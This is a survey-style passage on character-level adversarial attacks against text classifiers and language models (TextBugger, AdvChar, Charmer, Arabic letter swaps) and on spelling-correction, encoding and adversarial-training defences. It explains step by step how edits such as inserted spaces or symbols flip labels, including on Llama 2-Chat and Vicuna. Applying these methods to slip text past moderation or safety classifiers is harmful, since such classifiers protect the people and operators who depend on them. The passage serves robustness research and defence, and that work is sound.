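In a review of average length, 1.2% of the words amounts to two or three words, and 8.6% to eighteen or nineteen. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words and still succeeded less often than TextBugger, which Li and colleagues attribute to DeepWordBug's random choice of edits. Across the ten targets, TextBugger's success rate ranged from 65.7% to 100% on IMDB and from 65.5% to 98.8% on the shorter reviews.

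Li and colleagues measured how long their attack took rather than how many queries it made. Even at the 99 seconds per review needed for IBM's service, altering a hundred reviews would have taken less than three hours. An attacker could also prepare texts without querying the service. Texts that Li and colleagues had altered to fool their own models also fooled the four companies' services in 14.5% to 39.5% of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the service.

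The companies kept their models private, so outsiders couldn't see which component failed, but the successful edits give some indication. Inserted spaces were the most common change against Microsoft and Amazon, and replaced characters were the most common against IBM. Both changes stop a word from matching its vocabulary entry. Li and colleagues also found that changing only the capitalization of a letter, as in "No" for "no", could affect the prediction. They suspect that some models had learned separate vectors for the two forms, which lower-casing the text during cleaning would have prevented.

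To see whether people noticed the changes, Li and colleagues showed 297 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They spotted 30% of the added errors, compared with 38% of the errors already there. This is much better evidence than there is for DeepWordBug. But the results combine film reviews with toxic comments, and a long review usually contains enough other clues to its sentiment to make up for a few altered words.

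A spelling checker stopped many of the attacks, but not those that replaced whole words. Adversarial training also looked promising. Adding 2,000 altered texts to an LSTM's training data cut the attack's success rate on IMDB from 86.7% to 11.6%, while accuracy on clean texts fell only from 90.7% to 88.6%. But Li and colleagues define the success rate here as the share of adversarial texts that the retrained model got wrong, which suggests that they reused texts made to fool the original model. An attacker who queried the retrained model would probably succeed more often, as HotFlip's stronger search did against a model trained on examples from its quicker version.

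Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problem in their next versions. The paper includes no follow-up test, so the success rates apply to the services of 2018 and may not hold for current ones.

### AdvChar: changing the label but not the explanation

The more recent evidence comes from open models. In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers paired with an explanation tool, which scores each word's contribution to the label. An analyst might use such a tool to check a suspicious result, and the scores could reveal an attack that makes the classifier rely on odd words.

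AdvChar ranks words by the importance that the explanation tool gives them. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it replaces one character with a similar-looking one that is unknown to the model. If the label stays the same, it moves on to the next word. The attack aims to change the label while the explanation still highlights much the same words, so it stops if the order of importance changes by more than a set limit.

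Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested AdvChar on seven models: GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT, Electra, CANINE, FNet and XLM-R. They used three explanation tools. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the text, SHAP divides the credit for the prediction among the words, and saliency maps use the gradient. They also ran TextBugger on the same models, and the preprint by Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, lists its results model by model. Averaged over the seven models, the results on SST-2 are:

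| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69% | 38 | 9.0 |
| AdvChar with SHAP | 65% | 21 | 1.9 |
| AdvChar with saliency maps | 73% | 61 | 2.1 |
| AdvChar with LIME | 70% | 18 | 1.7 |

TextBugger still worked on most of these sentences, but AdvChar succeeded about as often with far fewer edits. On SST-2, AdvChar changed about two characters on average. On longer news items and questions, AdvChar with SHAP changed around four.

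The query counts probably understate how many queries AdvChar needs. LIME builds its explanation from the model's outputs on many altered copies of the text, and an average of 18 queries is too few to include many of those. AdvChar also needs a service that shows customers its explanations, whereas TextBugger needs only the scores.

The explanations stayed similar but not identical. Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured the overlap between the explanations before and after the attack by dividing the number of words highlighted in both by the number highlighted in at least one. If each explanation highlights five words and they share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. On SST-2 the overlap was between 0.57 and 0.77 for AdvChar and between 0.28 and 0.36 for TextBugger. Two people also compared some of the explanations by eye. That doesn't establish that an analyst would be fooled, since a "positive"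 label with "terrible" highlighted as the main reason ought to look strange.

CANINE reads characters directly and has no subword vocabulary, yet AdvChar succeeded against it on 71% of SST-2 sentences, averaged over the three tools, compared with 75% for BERT. Removing the tokenizer evidently doesn't protect a model from characters that were rare or absent in its training data.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues got better results with a more thorough cleaning step, a filter in front of three of the models that turns similar-looking characters into plain letters, strips accents and deletes zero-width characters. It cut AdvChar's success rate to 22% for GPT-2, 18% for DistilBERT and 14% for BERT, without any retraining. Training on texts with randomly inserted symbols cut it to 24% or 25%. They don't report clean accuracy with either defence, so we don't know whether the defences make the models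 less accurate on unaltered text.

### Similar letters in Arabic

In English, an attacker has to use a digit or a letter from another script to get a similar-looking character, but Arabic has similar-looking letters in its own alphabet. Several differ only in their dots, such as ب (b), ت (t) and ث (th). Alshemali and Kalita sorted such letters into 13 groups in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* (2021), based on the spelling mistakes of people learning Arabic.

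Their attack finds the most important word with DeepWordBug's replace-1 score. It then tries every swap within the groups, discards those that produce a real word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. They tested it on 1,280 book reviews from BRAD, a collection of Arabic reviews that average 60 words. Changing one letter in one word cut the accuracy of a word-level LSTM from 80.0% to 54.5% and that of a convolutional network from 82.0% to 61.1%. In one example, changing one letter in the word for "interesting" caused a positive review to be classified as negative.

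Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, found a much smaller effect on reviews from the same collection. Their attack on a BERT sentiment classifier replaces a letter with one that sounds similar, such as س (s) with the heavier ص, or adds an alif, which is sometimes silent, to the end of the word.

| Words altered, one character each | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
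|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.08% | – |
| 1 | 71.84% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 70.86% | 3.22 |
| 5 | 69.23% | 4.85 |

Laatyaoui and Saber report an average accuracy reduction of 3.44%. This figure is the mean of the three drops, so it is in percentage points. Relative to the original accuracy, the reduction is 4.6%. With one edit, the attack success rate was about 3%, compared with 32% for Alshemali and Kalita's attack on the LSTM.

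The choice of edit accounts for some of the difference. Laatyaoui and Saber apply a fixed rule with few possible replacements and don't query the model to find the best one. When they ran Alshemali and Kalita's attack on their own classifier, accuracy fell by 4.28 points, nearly twice as much as with their own single edit. But the same attack had lowered the older models' accuracy by 21 and 25 points, so most of the difference must have another cause.

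The ranking may be part of the reason. Laatyaoui and Saber used DeepWordBug's combined score, which Gao and colleagues had designed for recurrent networks and which did much worse than replace-1 on their convolutional network. BERT isn't recurrent either. Choosing the word at random still caused a 1.20-point drop, so the ranking added only about one point to the drop.

The classifier is the most likely cause. Laatyaoui and Saber started from bert-base-uncased, a BERT model trained on English, and used its tokenizer. The tokenizer's vocabulary has few Arabic pieces longer than a letter, so it probably splits most Arabic words into single letters. Changing a letter then alters one token out of several, instead of turning the whole word into an unknown token as in the older models. The model also had to learn Arabic from the reviews alone. It was less accurate on clean text than the two simpler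 networks, although the tests aren't identical. A model that hasn't learned to rely on particular words loses less accuracy when they are misspelled.

If this explanation is right, the 3.44 points are a poor guide to how well Arabic sentiment classifiers withstand misspellings. A direct attack on AraBERT, a model trained on Arabic, would be a better test. Laatyaoui and Saber only checked whether the 696 texts that had fooled their own model also fooled AraBERT, and 219 did.

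## Correcting the spelling before classifying

A spelling checker stopped many of TextBugger's edits, so an obvious defence is to correct the spelling of every text before classifying it. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained a network to predict the intended words. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave similarly spelled words the same code, so that most misspellings leave the classifier's input unchanged. Both defences did well in their own tests, but those tests restricted which letters the attacker could change.

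### One or two edits against BERT

Pruthi and colleagues attacked a BERT sentiment classifier trained on SST film reviews. The attack could swap two neighbouring letters inside a word, delete or insert a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. When allowed one edit, it tried every option until the label changed. When allowed two, it kept the first edit that lowered the model's confidence most, then tried every option on the remaining words.

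One edit cut accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%, far below chance. The predicted label for "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" switched to negative when "beautiful" was misspelled as "beuatiful". In a small check of whether the edits had changed the meaning, human readers saw the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a model, and in 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

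A word-level LSTM was less accurate than BERT on clean text (79.2%) but more accurate under attack, at 58.6% after one edit and 40.2% after two. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer chances to change the LSTM's label, because a misspelling usually just erases the word in a word-level model, whereas BERT receives different pieces for each misspelling.

Adversarial training barely helped BERT. Its accuracy was 47.0% after one edit and 20.2% after two, because the retrained model didn't handle misspellings of words that hadn't been attacked during training.

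### Guessing the word from its letters

The recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues put in front of the classifier extends a network from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016). It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order. "University", for example, becomes a first "U", a last "y", two "i"s and one each of "n", "v", "e", "r", "s" and "t". A recurrent network processes these representations in both directions along the sentence and predicts a word from its vocabulary for each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on film reviews to which they had added random misspellings.

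Swapping two middle letters doesn't change the counts, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are the same input to the recogniser. The other edits change the counts, so the network has to rely on the remaining letters and the surrounding words. Sakaguchi and colleagues' version, tested on news text, restored 99% of words with scrambled middles and 97% of words with an inserted letter, but only 86% of words with a deleted letter. Deleting a letter removes information, so "place" can become "pace", another real word, and "mss" might stand for "mess", "mass" or "miss".

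The recogniser's vocabulary holds 10,000 words, while the reviews contain more than 16,000. For many rare words it therefore answers "unknown", even if the spelling is correct. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling such words:

- pass the word on as typed;
- replace it with "a", a neutral word about equally common in positive and negative reviews;
- ask a background recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with about 78,000 different words.

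The table shows how BERT did with each. The word errors come from a separate test in which nearly every longer word had a random misspelling.

| Fallback | Word errors | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no recogniser) | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on as typed | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
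| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With the neutral word, one edit still made the model misclassify about 15% of the sentences it had originally classified correctly, compared with 49% without a recogniser. Swaps alone had no effect. Clean accuracy fell by two points, and the loss can be larger on other tasks. In a test on 200 pairs of possible paraphrases, the neutral word lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84%, partly by erasing correctly spelled names.

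### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the safest

The background recogniser made the fewest word errors, yet the neutral word protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Take a sentence $s$, choose one word, and let $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ be the versions of the sentence with every allowed misspelling of that word. If $W$ is the recogniser and $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input, then

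$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct inputs among }V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right].$$

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "dreadful". The recogniser restores six and marks the other four as unknown. If it passes those four on as typed, BERT receives five different inputs, and the sensitivity is 0.5. If it replaces each of the four with "a", BERT receives only two, and the sensitivity is 0.2. A background recogniser might restore two of the four and replace the others with "doleful" and "dutiful", giving three inputs and a sensitivity of 0.3. It makes two errors instead of four, but "dutiful" could push the review towards positive, whereas "a" only removes the word.

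The sensitivities measured for BERT follow the same order, at 30.3% for passing words on, 14.7% for the background recogniser and 11.3% for the neutral word. A word-level classifier treats all strings outside its vocabulary alike, so passing them on should be as safe as replacing them with the neutral word "a". Both methods did have the same sensitivity, 11.3%, and the same accuracy after one edit, 63.2%, compared with 13.1% and 59.6% for the background recogniser.

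Sensitivity is less useful for comparing kinds of edit. With the neutral word, it was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although insertions lowered BERT's accuracy by ten points and swaps didn't lower it at all. A word allows only a handful of swaps but a hundred or more insertions, so a single output is a much larger share of the swaps.

### Giving similar spellings the same code

Jones and colleagues tested the neutral-word defence against an attacker who could make one edit in every word of the sentence. With this defence, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 89.6% to 53.2%. Their own defence replaces each word with a code instead of trying to find the intended word. It sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and uses the most frequent word in each cluster as the code. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it. Any other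 string becomes a mask, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. They then fine-tune BERT on the coded sentences.

Their example uses five words that begin with "a" and end with "t": "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". An attacker who leaves the outer letters alone can reach some misspellings from more than one of them:

| Misspelling | Possible originals |
|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt |
| aet | at, abet |
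| auet | aunt, abet |
| abot | abet, about |
| abrut | about, abrupt |

If each word has its own code, changing "aunt" to "aut" gives it the code of "at", so the attacker has changed BERT's input. Putting all five words in one cluster prevents this, but BERT can then no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity. Written as a cost to minimise, their compromise is

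$$(1-\gamma)\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|+\gamma\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_w\rVert^2,$$

where $\rho(w)$ is the word's frequency and $|B(w)|$ is the number of codes that its misspellings can reach. In the second sum, $v_w$ is a one-hot vector for the word and $\mu_w$ is the average vector of its cluster, weighted by frequency. This sum is zero when every word has its own code, and it grows most when two frequent words share one. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which worked best on SST-2 development data.

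Let the frequencies be 60% for "at", 34% for "about", 3% for "aunt", 2% for "abrupt" and 1% for "abet" (invented values).

| Clusters | Codes reachable per word | Lost distinctions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Each word separate | 1.08 | 0 | 0.76 |
| "at", "aunt", "abet" / "about", "abrupt" | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The two-cluster version scores best of the three because only "abet" can still reach two codes, and that word is rare. The search starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most improves the total score, until no merge improves it.

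Maximum stability would require words to share a cluster whenever a chain of shared misspellings connects them, which can erase sentiment. For example, "he", "have" and "hate" can all become "hae", so they would get the same code, and "I hate it" would be encoded the same way as "I have it".

### The cost in clean accuracy

The codes also let researchers check every allowed attack. "The movie was miserable" has about 432 million allowed misspellings, and an average SST-2 sentence has around $10^{97}$. But after coding, most sentences have fewer than nine versions, and 66% of SST-2 sentences have only one. Jones and colleagues ran BERT on all versions and counted a sentence as correct only if BERT labelled every one correctly. They counted the very few sentences with more than 10,000 versions as failures. The other systems have too many versions to check, so their accuracy figures under attack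 are upper limits from a partial search.

| System on SST-2 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | at most 8.7% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 89.6% | at most 53.2% |
| BERT with maximum-stability codes | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| BERT with compromise codes | 83.1% | 80.7% |

The compromise codes nearly eliminate the damage from these attacks, but they lower accuracy on clean text by 10.7 points. By the figures in the table, plain BERT would label more texts correctly if fewer than about 13% of them were attacks. A shop that sorts ordinary customer reviews would probably be better off without the codes, while a filter that people constantly try to evade might need them.

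Most of the loss in accuracy comes from insertions, deletions and replacements, because they connect many real words. When the attacker could only rearrange the middle letters, even the maximum-stability codes kept 93.2% accuracy on SST-2, with or without an attack, because few words differ only in the order of their middle letters, as "salt" and "slat" do.

More recent evidence on repairing text is discouraging, though it concerns reasoning rather than sentiment. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of four open-weight language models on mathematics problems and yes-or-no questions. A repair step replaced each suspicious word with the most frequent vocabulary word within two edits. It restored 67% of the misspelled words, but accuracy didn't recover significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and in one it got significantly worse. Each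 combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed a small benefit. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models handled typos better than smaller ones but still lost accuracy, so using a larger model isn't a complete solution either.

### Which edits the attackers could make

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five restrictions on the attacker in the tests of the two defences: the attacker may not change a word's first letter, change its last letter, edit a word of fewer than four letters, edit the same word twice, or use characters other than lowercase English letters. The two papers differ in some details.

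| | Pruthi and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First and last letters | Fixed | Fixed |
| Words under four letters | Off limits | Allowed ("was" to "wis") |
| Very common words such as "the" | Off limits | Allowed |
| Edits per word | One | One |
| Words edited per sentence | One or two | Any number |
| Replacement letters | Neighbouring keys only | Any lowercase letter |

These rules also exclude spaces, digits and accented letters, so they would not have allowed TextBugger's "aw ful" and "terrib1e". TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, includes limits on word length, common words and repeated edits in its version of Pruthi and colleagues' attack, so later tests that use that version with its default settings have the same limits.

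The ban on changing outer letters comes from research on reading. In *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) concluded from experiments with adults and children that readers identify middle letters largely regardless of their position. In 2003 a scrambled paragraph spread online with the claim that research at "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" had found that only the first and last letters of a word need to be in the right place. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge knew of no such research there and showed that the claim was false. "Magltheuansr", for "manslaughter", keeps the first and last letters in place but is very hard to read. Davis suggested that the paragraph was easy to read because its short words were intact or nearly so and most of its swaps involved neighbouring letters.

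Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read. The students read 255 words a minute in normal text, 227 with middle letters swapped, 189 with letters swapped at the ends of words and 163 with letters swapped at the beginnings. Edits to outer letters disturb readers more, which supports restricting edits to inner letters if the attacker wants to go unnoticed.

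But the same research doesn't support all the edits that the two papers allow. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing middle letters with dissimilar ones, as in "prkylem" for "problem", tripled reading time and impaired comprehension. Both papers allow replacements in the middle of a word, though only one per word. Some of these may slow readers more than a forbidden swap at the beginning would.

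Readers can also understand the point of a sentence even when they read it more slowly. The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half reported not understanding a few words. A review can be obviously negative even if the reader doesn't understand one of its words, so a real attacker has little reason to obey these restrictions. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted them, their attack succeeded against both defences every time.

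## Charmer: searching for the smallest edit that changes the label

Charmer, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, is the attack that defeated both spelling defences. DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank words once and misspell the highest-ranked ones. Charmer ranks individual character positions, tries every available character at the most promising positions, and ranks the positions again after each edit. It is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's scores.

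### One rule for three kinds of edit

Charmer treats insertions, deletions and replacements as the same operation. It first adds a placeholder (ξ) before, between and after the characters of the text, so "bad" becomes ξbξaξdξ. An edit then replaces one symbol in this longer string, and Charmer removes any placeholders that remain.

| Change to ξbξaξdξ | Result | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| The ξ after "b" becomes "r" | brad | Insertion |
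| "b" becomes "s" | sad | Replacement |
| "d" becomes ξ | ba | Deletion |

If $\phi$ adds the placeholders and $\psi$ removes them, every text $S'$ that is one edit away from $S$ has the form

$$S'=\psi\big(\phi(S)\stackrel{i}{\leftarrow}c\big),$$

where $i$ is a position in the longer string and $c$ is the placeholder or a character from the alphabet $\Gamma$. A text of $|S|$ characters has $2|S|+1$ positions, so there are at most $(2|S|+1)(|\Gamma|+1)$ such texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use only characters that occur in the test data. For SST-2 that makes 55, including the lowercase letters, the space and common punctuation marks.

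### One round on a short sentence

Suppose a classifier labels "the film was terrible" as negative, with a loss of −2.1. (The losses in this example are invented.) As before, the label changes when the loss reaches zero. The sentence has 21 characters, so it has 43 positions.

Charmer begins by finding the positions where a change matters most. It puts a test character, the space, at each position in turn and records the loss. Where the text already has a space, it deletes the space instead. Four of the 43 results might be:

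| Position tested | Text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the middle of "terrible" | the film was terr ible | −0.4 |
| Space before "terrible" | the film wasterrible | −1.1 |
| "i" of "film" | the f lm was terrible | −1.9 |
| Gap at the start of "was" | the film  was terrible | −2.1 |

Charmer keeps the 20 positions with the highest losses and tries all 55 characters and the placeholder at each one. If "terr.ible" has a loss of −0.1, "terr?ible" has a loss of +0.2 and no other text has a higher loss, Charmer chooses "terr?ible". The label is now positive, so the attack stops. If −0.1 had been the highest loss, Charmer would have kept "terr.ible" and started a second round by ranking all 45 positions of the new text.

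The round takes 43 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 56 = 1,120 to try the characters, or 1,163 in total. Trying every character at every position would take 2,408, so the shortlist about halves the number of queries for this short sentence. It saves much more on longer sentences, such as the average SST-2 sentence with 214 positions, where a round takes about 1,330 queries instead of about 12,000.

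The number 20 is a compromise. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues varied it from 1 to 70 on SST-2, the success rate rose with each increase, but only slightly beyond 20. Choosing the positions at random worked much worse. They also tested a faster version, Charmer-Fast, which keeps only the best position and would need 99 queries for a round on the example sentence.

Charmer keeps the best edit in each round, so it can miss a pair of edits that do little separately but change the label together. It may therefore use more edits than necessary, and its edit distances are upper limits on the smallest change that would work.

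### Results against BERT

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on the 872 sentences of an SST-2 evaluation set, with a limit of ten edits per sentence. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but a different training procedure. They ran the older attacks with default settings.

| Attack | Success on BERT | Average edit distance | Similarity | Seconds per sentence | Success on RoBERTa |
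|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 84.27% |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 61.10% |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | 90.94% | 2.22 | 0.85 | 4.86 | 92.93% |
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 95.00% |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 99.39% |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 99.51% |

Charmer changed BERT's label on every sentence that the model had classified correctly. A single edit was enough for 64.02% of them, so an attack limited to one edit would leave BERT right on about a third of all the sentences. The average was 1.47 edits per attacked sentence, so those that needed more than one edit took about 2.3 each.

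Some of Charmer's lead comes from looser rules. TextBugger stops when the similarity score falls to 0.8, and Pruthi and colleagues' attack doesn't change the first or last letter of a word. But Charmer's search is also better, since it still succeeded on 96.65% of the sentences, with an average of 1.86 edits, under the restrictions from the spelling-defence tests.

The longer news items in AG's News were slightly harder to attack. Charmer could make up to 20 edits and succeeded on 98.51% of them with an average of 3.68 edits. DeepWordBug succeeded on 60.51% with an average of 11.75, and TextBugger on 50.85% with an average of 19.79.

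Charmer's weak point is the number of queries it needs. It makes about 1,330 per round and roughly 2,000 to attack an average SST-2 sentence, whereas TextBugger needed 38 in tests by Abdukhamidov and colleagues. The number hardly mattered on the researchers' own graphics processor, which can score many candidates at once. It would matter more against a commercial service, but all of Charmer's tests used open models.

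An attacker could try to avoid these queries by preparing the texts on another model, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that this usually fails. Their highest success rate was 55.48%, when they used texts made for BERT against RoBERTa on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On AG's News, the success rate never exceeded 9.77% for any pair of models.

### What the inserted characters do

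Charmer most often inserts punctuation marks and symbols, such as brackets, full stops, commas, question marks, percent signs and dollar signs. The tests included no human readers, so they did not measure whether an inserted mark also changes the feeling a reader takes from a sentence.

The published SST-2 examples suggest that such small edits work by changing how BERT's WordPiece tokenizer splits words. In a positive review, Charmer changed "charming" to "%harming". The tokenizer splits text at punctuation, so the model receives a percent sign followed by "harming", or pieces of it. In another positive review, the name "nolan" became "no$an", which puts the word "no" into the sentence. In a negative review, "bleak" became "ableak". WordPiece takes the longest matching piece first, so the first piece is probably "able".

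If these examples are typical, the attack makes the tokenizer produce a different word, sometimes one with the opposite sentiment, instead of only hiding the important word. Charmer produced no unknown tokens on SST-2, while 29% of TextBugger's altered sentences contained at least one.

Cleaning the text before classifying it would be less effective here than against look-alike letters. Percent and dollar signs are ordinary keyboard characters, so a filter for unusual Unicode characters would miss them. A rule that deletes punctuation inside words would repair "terr?ible", where the question mark was inserted, but it would turn "%harming" into "harming" because the percent sign replaced the "c".

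Rejecting improbable texts has a similar drawback. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A filter strict enough to reject the last sentence would also reject texts with accidental typos.

### Results against Llama 2

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna. For Llama 2, they put each SST-2 sentence into a prompt that asked whether the review was positive or negative and ended with "The answer is". They compared the model's probabilities for the two answers as the next word, which gives the same kind of loss as an ordinary classifier's scores.

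Each query to these models is slow, so the researchers added a shortcut to Charmer-Fast. They masked each token in turn to find the ten most influential ones, then tested at most 40 character positions within them. On Llama 2, the shortcut reduced the time per sentence from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds and the success rate only from 95.60% to 95.47%.

| Attack on SST-2 | Success on Llama 2-Chat | Average edit distance | Success on Vicuna | Average edit distance |
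|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 50.82% | 5.24 | 30.72% | 4.22 |
| TextBugger | 41.89% | 8.99 | 23.01% | 9.97 |
| TextFooler | 85.79% | 20.91 | 64.04% | 18.03 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.47% | 2.55 | 91.89% | 2.47 |

Charmer-Fast changed four times as many of Vicuna's labels as TextBugger did, with a quarter of the edits. The older attacks failed more often because they missed label-changing edits that existed for nearly every sentence. Testing Vicuna with TextBugger alone might therefore make chat models seem more resistant to misspellings than they are.

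Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for newer ones. The attack also needs the probabilities of the two answers, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Testing the spelling defences with other rules

To test the defences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues and put it in front of BERT. They also trained a BERT model on the codes of Jones and colleagues. They then ran Charmer on SST-2 both with and without the five restrictions they had identified in the earlier tests.

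| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, all restrictions | Attack success, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 96.65% | 100% |
| Word recogniser | 88.53% | 70.34% | 100% |
| Codes | 83.94% | 0.96% | 100% |

Within the restrictions, the model with the codes still classifies about 83% of all sentences correctly under attack, compared with 3% for undefended BERT, so the original claim of Jones and colleagues holds for the attacker they described. The recogniser helps less. Charmer's 70.34% is much higher than the damage Pruthi and colleagues measured, but they allowed only one or two edits, while Charmer could make up to ten.

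To find out which restrictions mattered, Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted them one at a time and kept the other four.

| Restriction lifted | Success against recogniser | Success against codes |
|---|---|---|
| (all five kept) | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| First letter fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Last letter fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| No words under four letters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
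| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |

Lifting the limits on short words and repeated edits made little difference. Lifting the limit on characters was enough to defeat either defence. With the codes, accuracy under attack fell from about 83% to below 2%.

This limit matters so much because it excludes the space character. Both defences treat spaces as word boundaries, so they process a word with a space inside it as two strings. The recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and the codes turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". Other characters can remove a word from the model's input. In one attacked sentence, "charming" became "æharming", which no cluster covers, so the model received only a mask in its place.

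The recogniser can help the attacker. Without restrictions, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat BERT with the recogniser, compared with 1.47 for BERT alone. In one positive review, changing one letter of "astounding" gave "antounding", which the recogniser corrected to "annoying". BERT alone might have split the misspelled word into uninformative pieces, but the recogniser gave it a clearly negative word.

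Designing a defence around a set of allowed edits is reasonable, because no defence can handle every possible change, but using the same set to define the test is a problem. The codes group words by the misspellings the rules allow, so a test under those rules can't show what happens to a word with a space in it. TextBugger had already used such spaces the year before Jones and colleagues published their defence.

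The results were less uniform on tasks other than sentiment. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, unrestricted Charmer succeeded on 86.38% of the examples with the recogniser in place. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded on only 65.93% against the codes. This lower rate is weak evidence of protection, because the coded model's accuracy on unedited examples was only 48.74%. About half the examples have each label, so always giving the same answer would do slightly better.

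Researchers still use the older restrictions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares methods for training language models, tests the models on text with the four kinds of typo that Pruthi and colleagues used. Every model gets the same typos, which the paper distinguishes from an attack adapted to each model. This test works for comparing how models handle ordinary typing errors, but an attacker who can query the model would probably do far more damage.

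### Training on Charmer's edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than correcting the spelling. They trained BERT on SST-2 with TRADES, a method that trains the model to label the original text correctly and to give similar scores to an attacked version of it. They generated the attacked versions with Charmer, using one edit each. For comparison, they trained BERT with TextGrad, an attack that uses gradients to choose word replacements. They ran each kind of adversarial training five times.

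| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one character edit | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Calculated from these figures, accuracy under a one-edit attack rose from about 33% to about 69% with Charmer's training, while accuracy on clean text fell by five points. This is more encouraging than the results against the codes, because the attacker could use spaces, punctuation and outer letters. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training barely helped BERT, but the two studies used different attacks and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

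The test still matched the training closely, since both used Charmer with one edit. The table doesn't show how the model would do against two or three edits. Word-replacement attacks remained as successful as before, so the model had learned to handle character edits without becoming more robust in general.

Training with TextGrad had the opposite weakness. The success rate of character edits rose by 3.32 points, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that this training makes models more vulnerable to them. But the standard deviation across the five runs was 4.87 points, so the increase could be chance. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that training against word replacement doesn't protect a model from character edits.

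### Faster training and newer attacks

Training with Charmer is slow because the model has to score more than a thousand candidates for each sentence, and the number depends on the sentence's length. Several of Charmer's designers helped develop a faster training attack called LEAF, described in *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). LEAF tests a space at, say, 50 random positions, chooses the most damaging position and tries 50 random characters there. This takes 100 queries regardless of the sentence's length.

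They used LEAF on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{S_i'}\big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\rVert^2,$$

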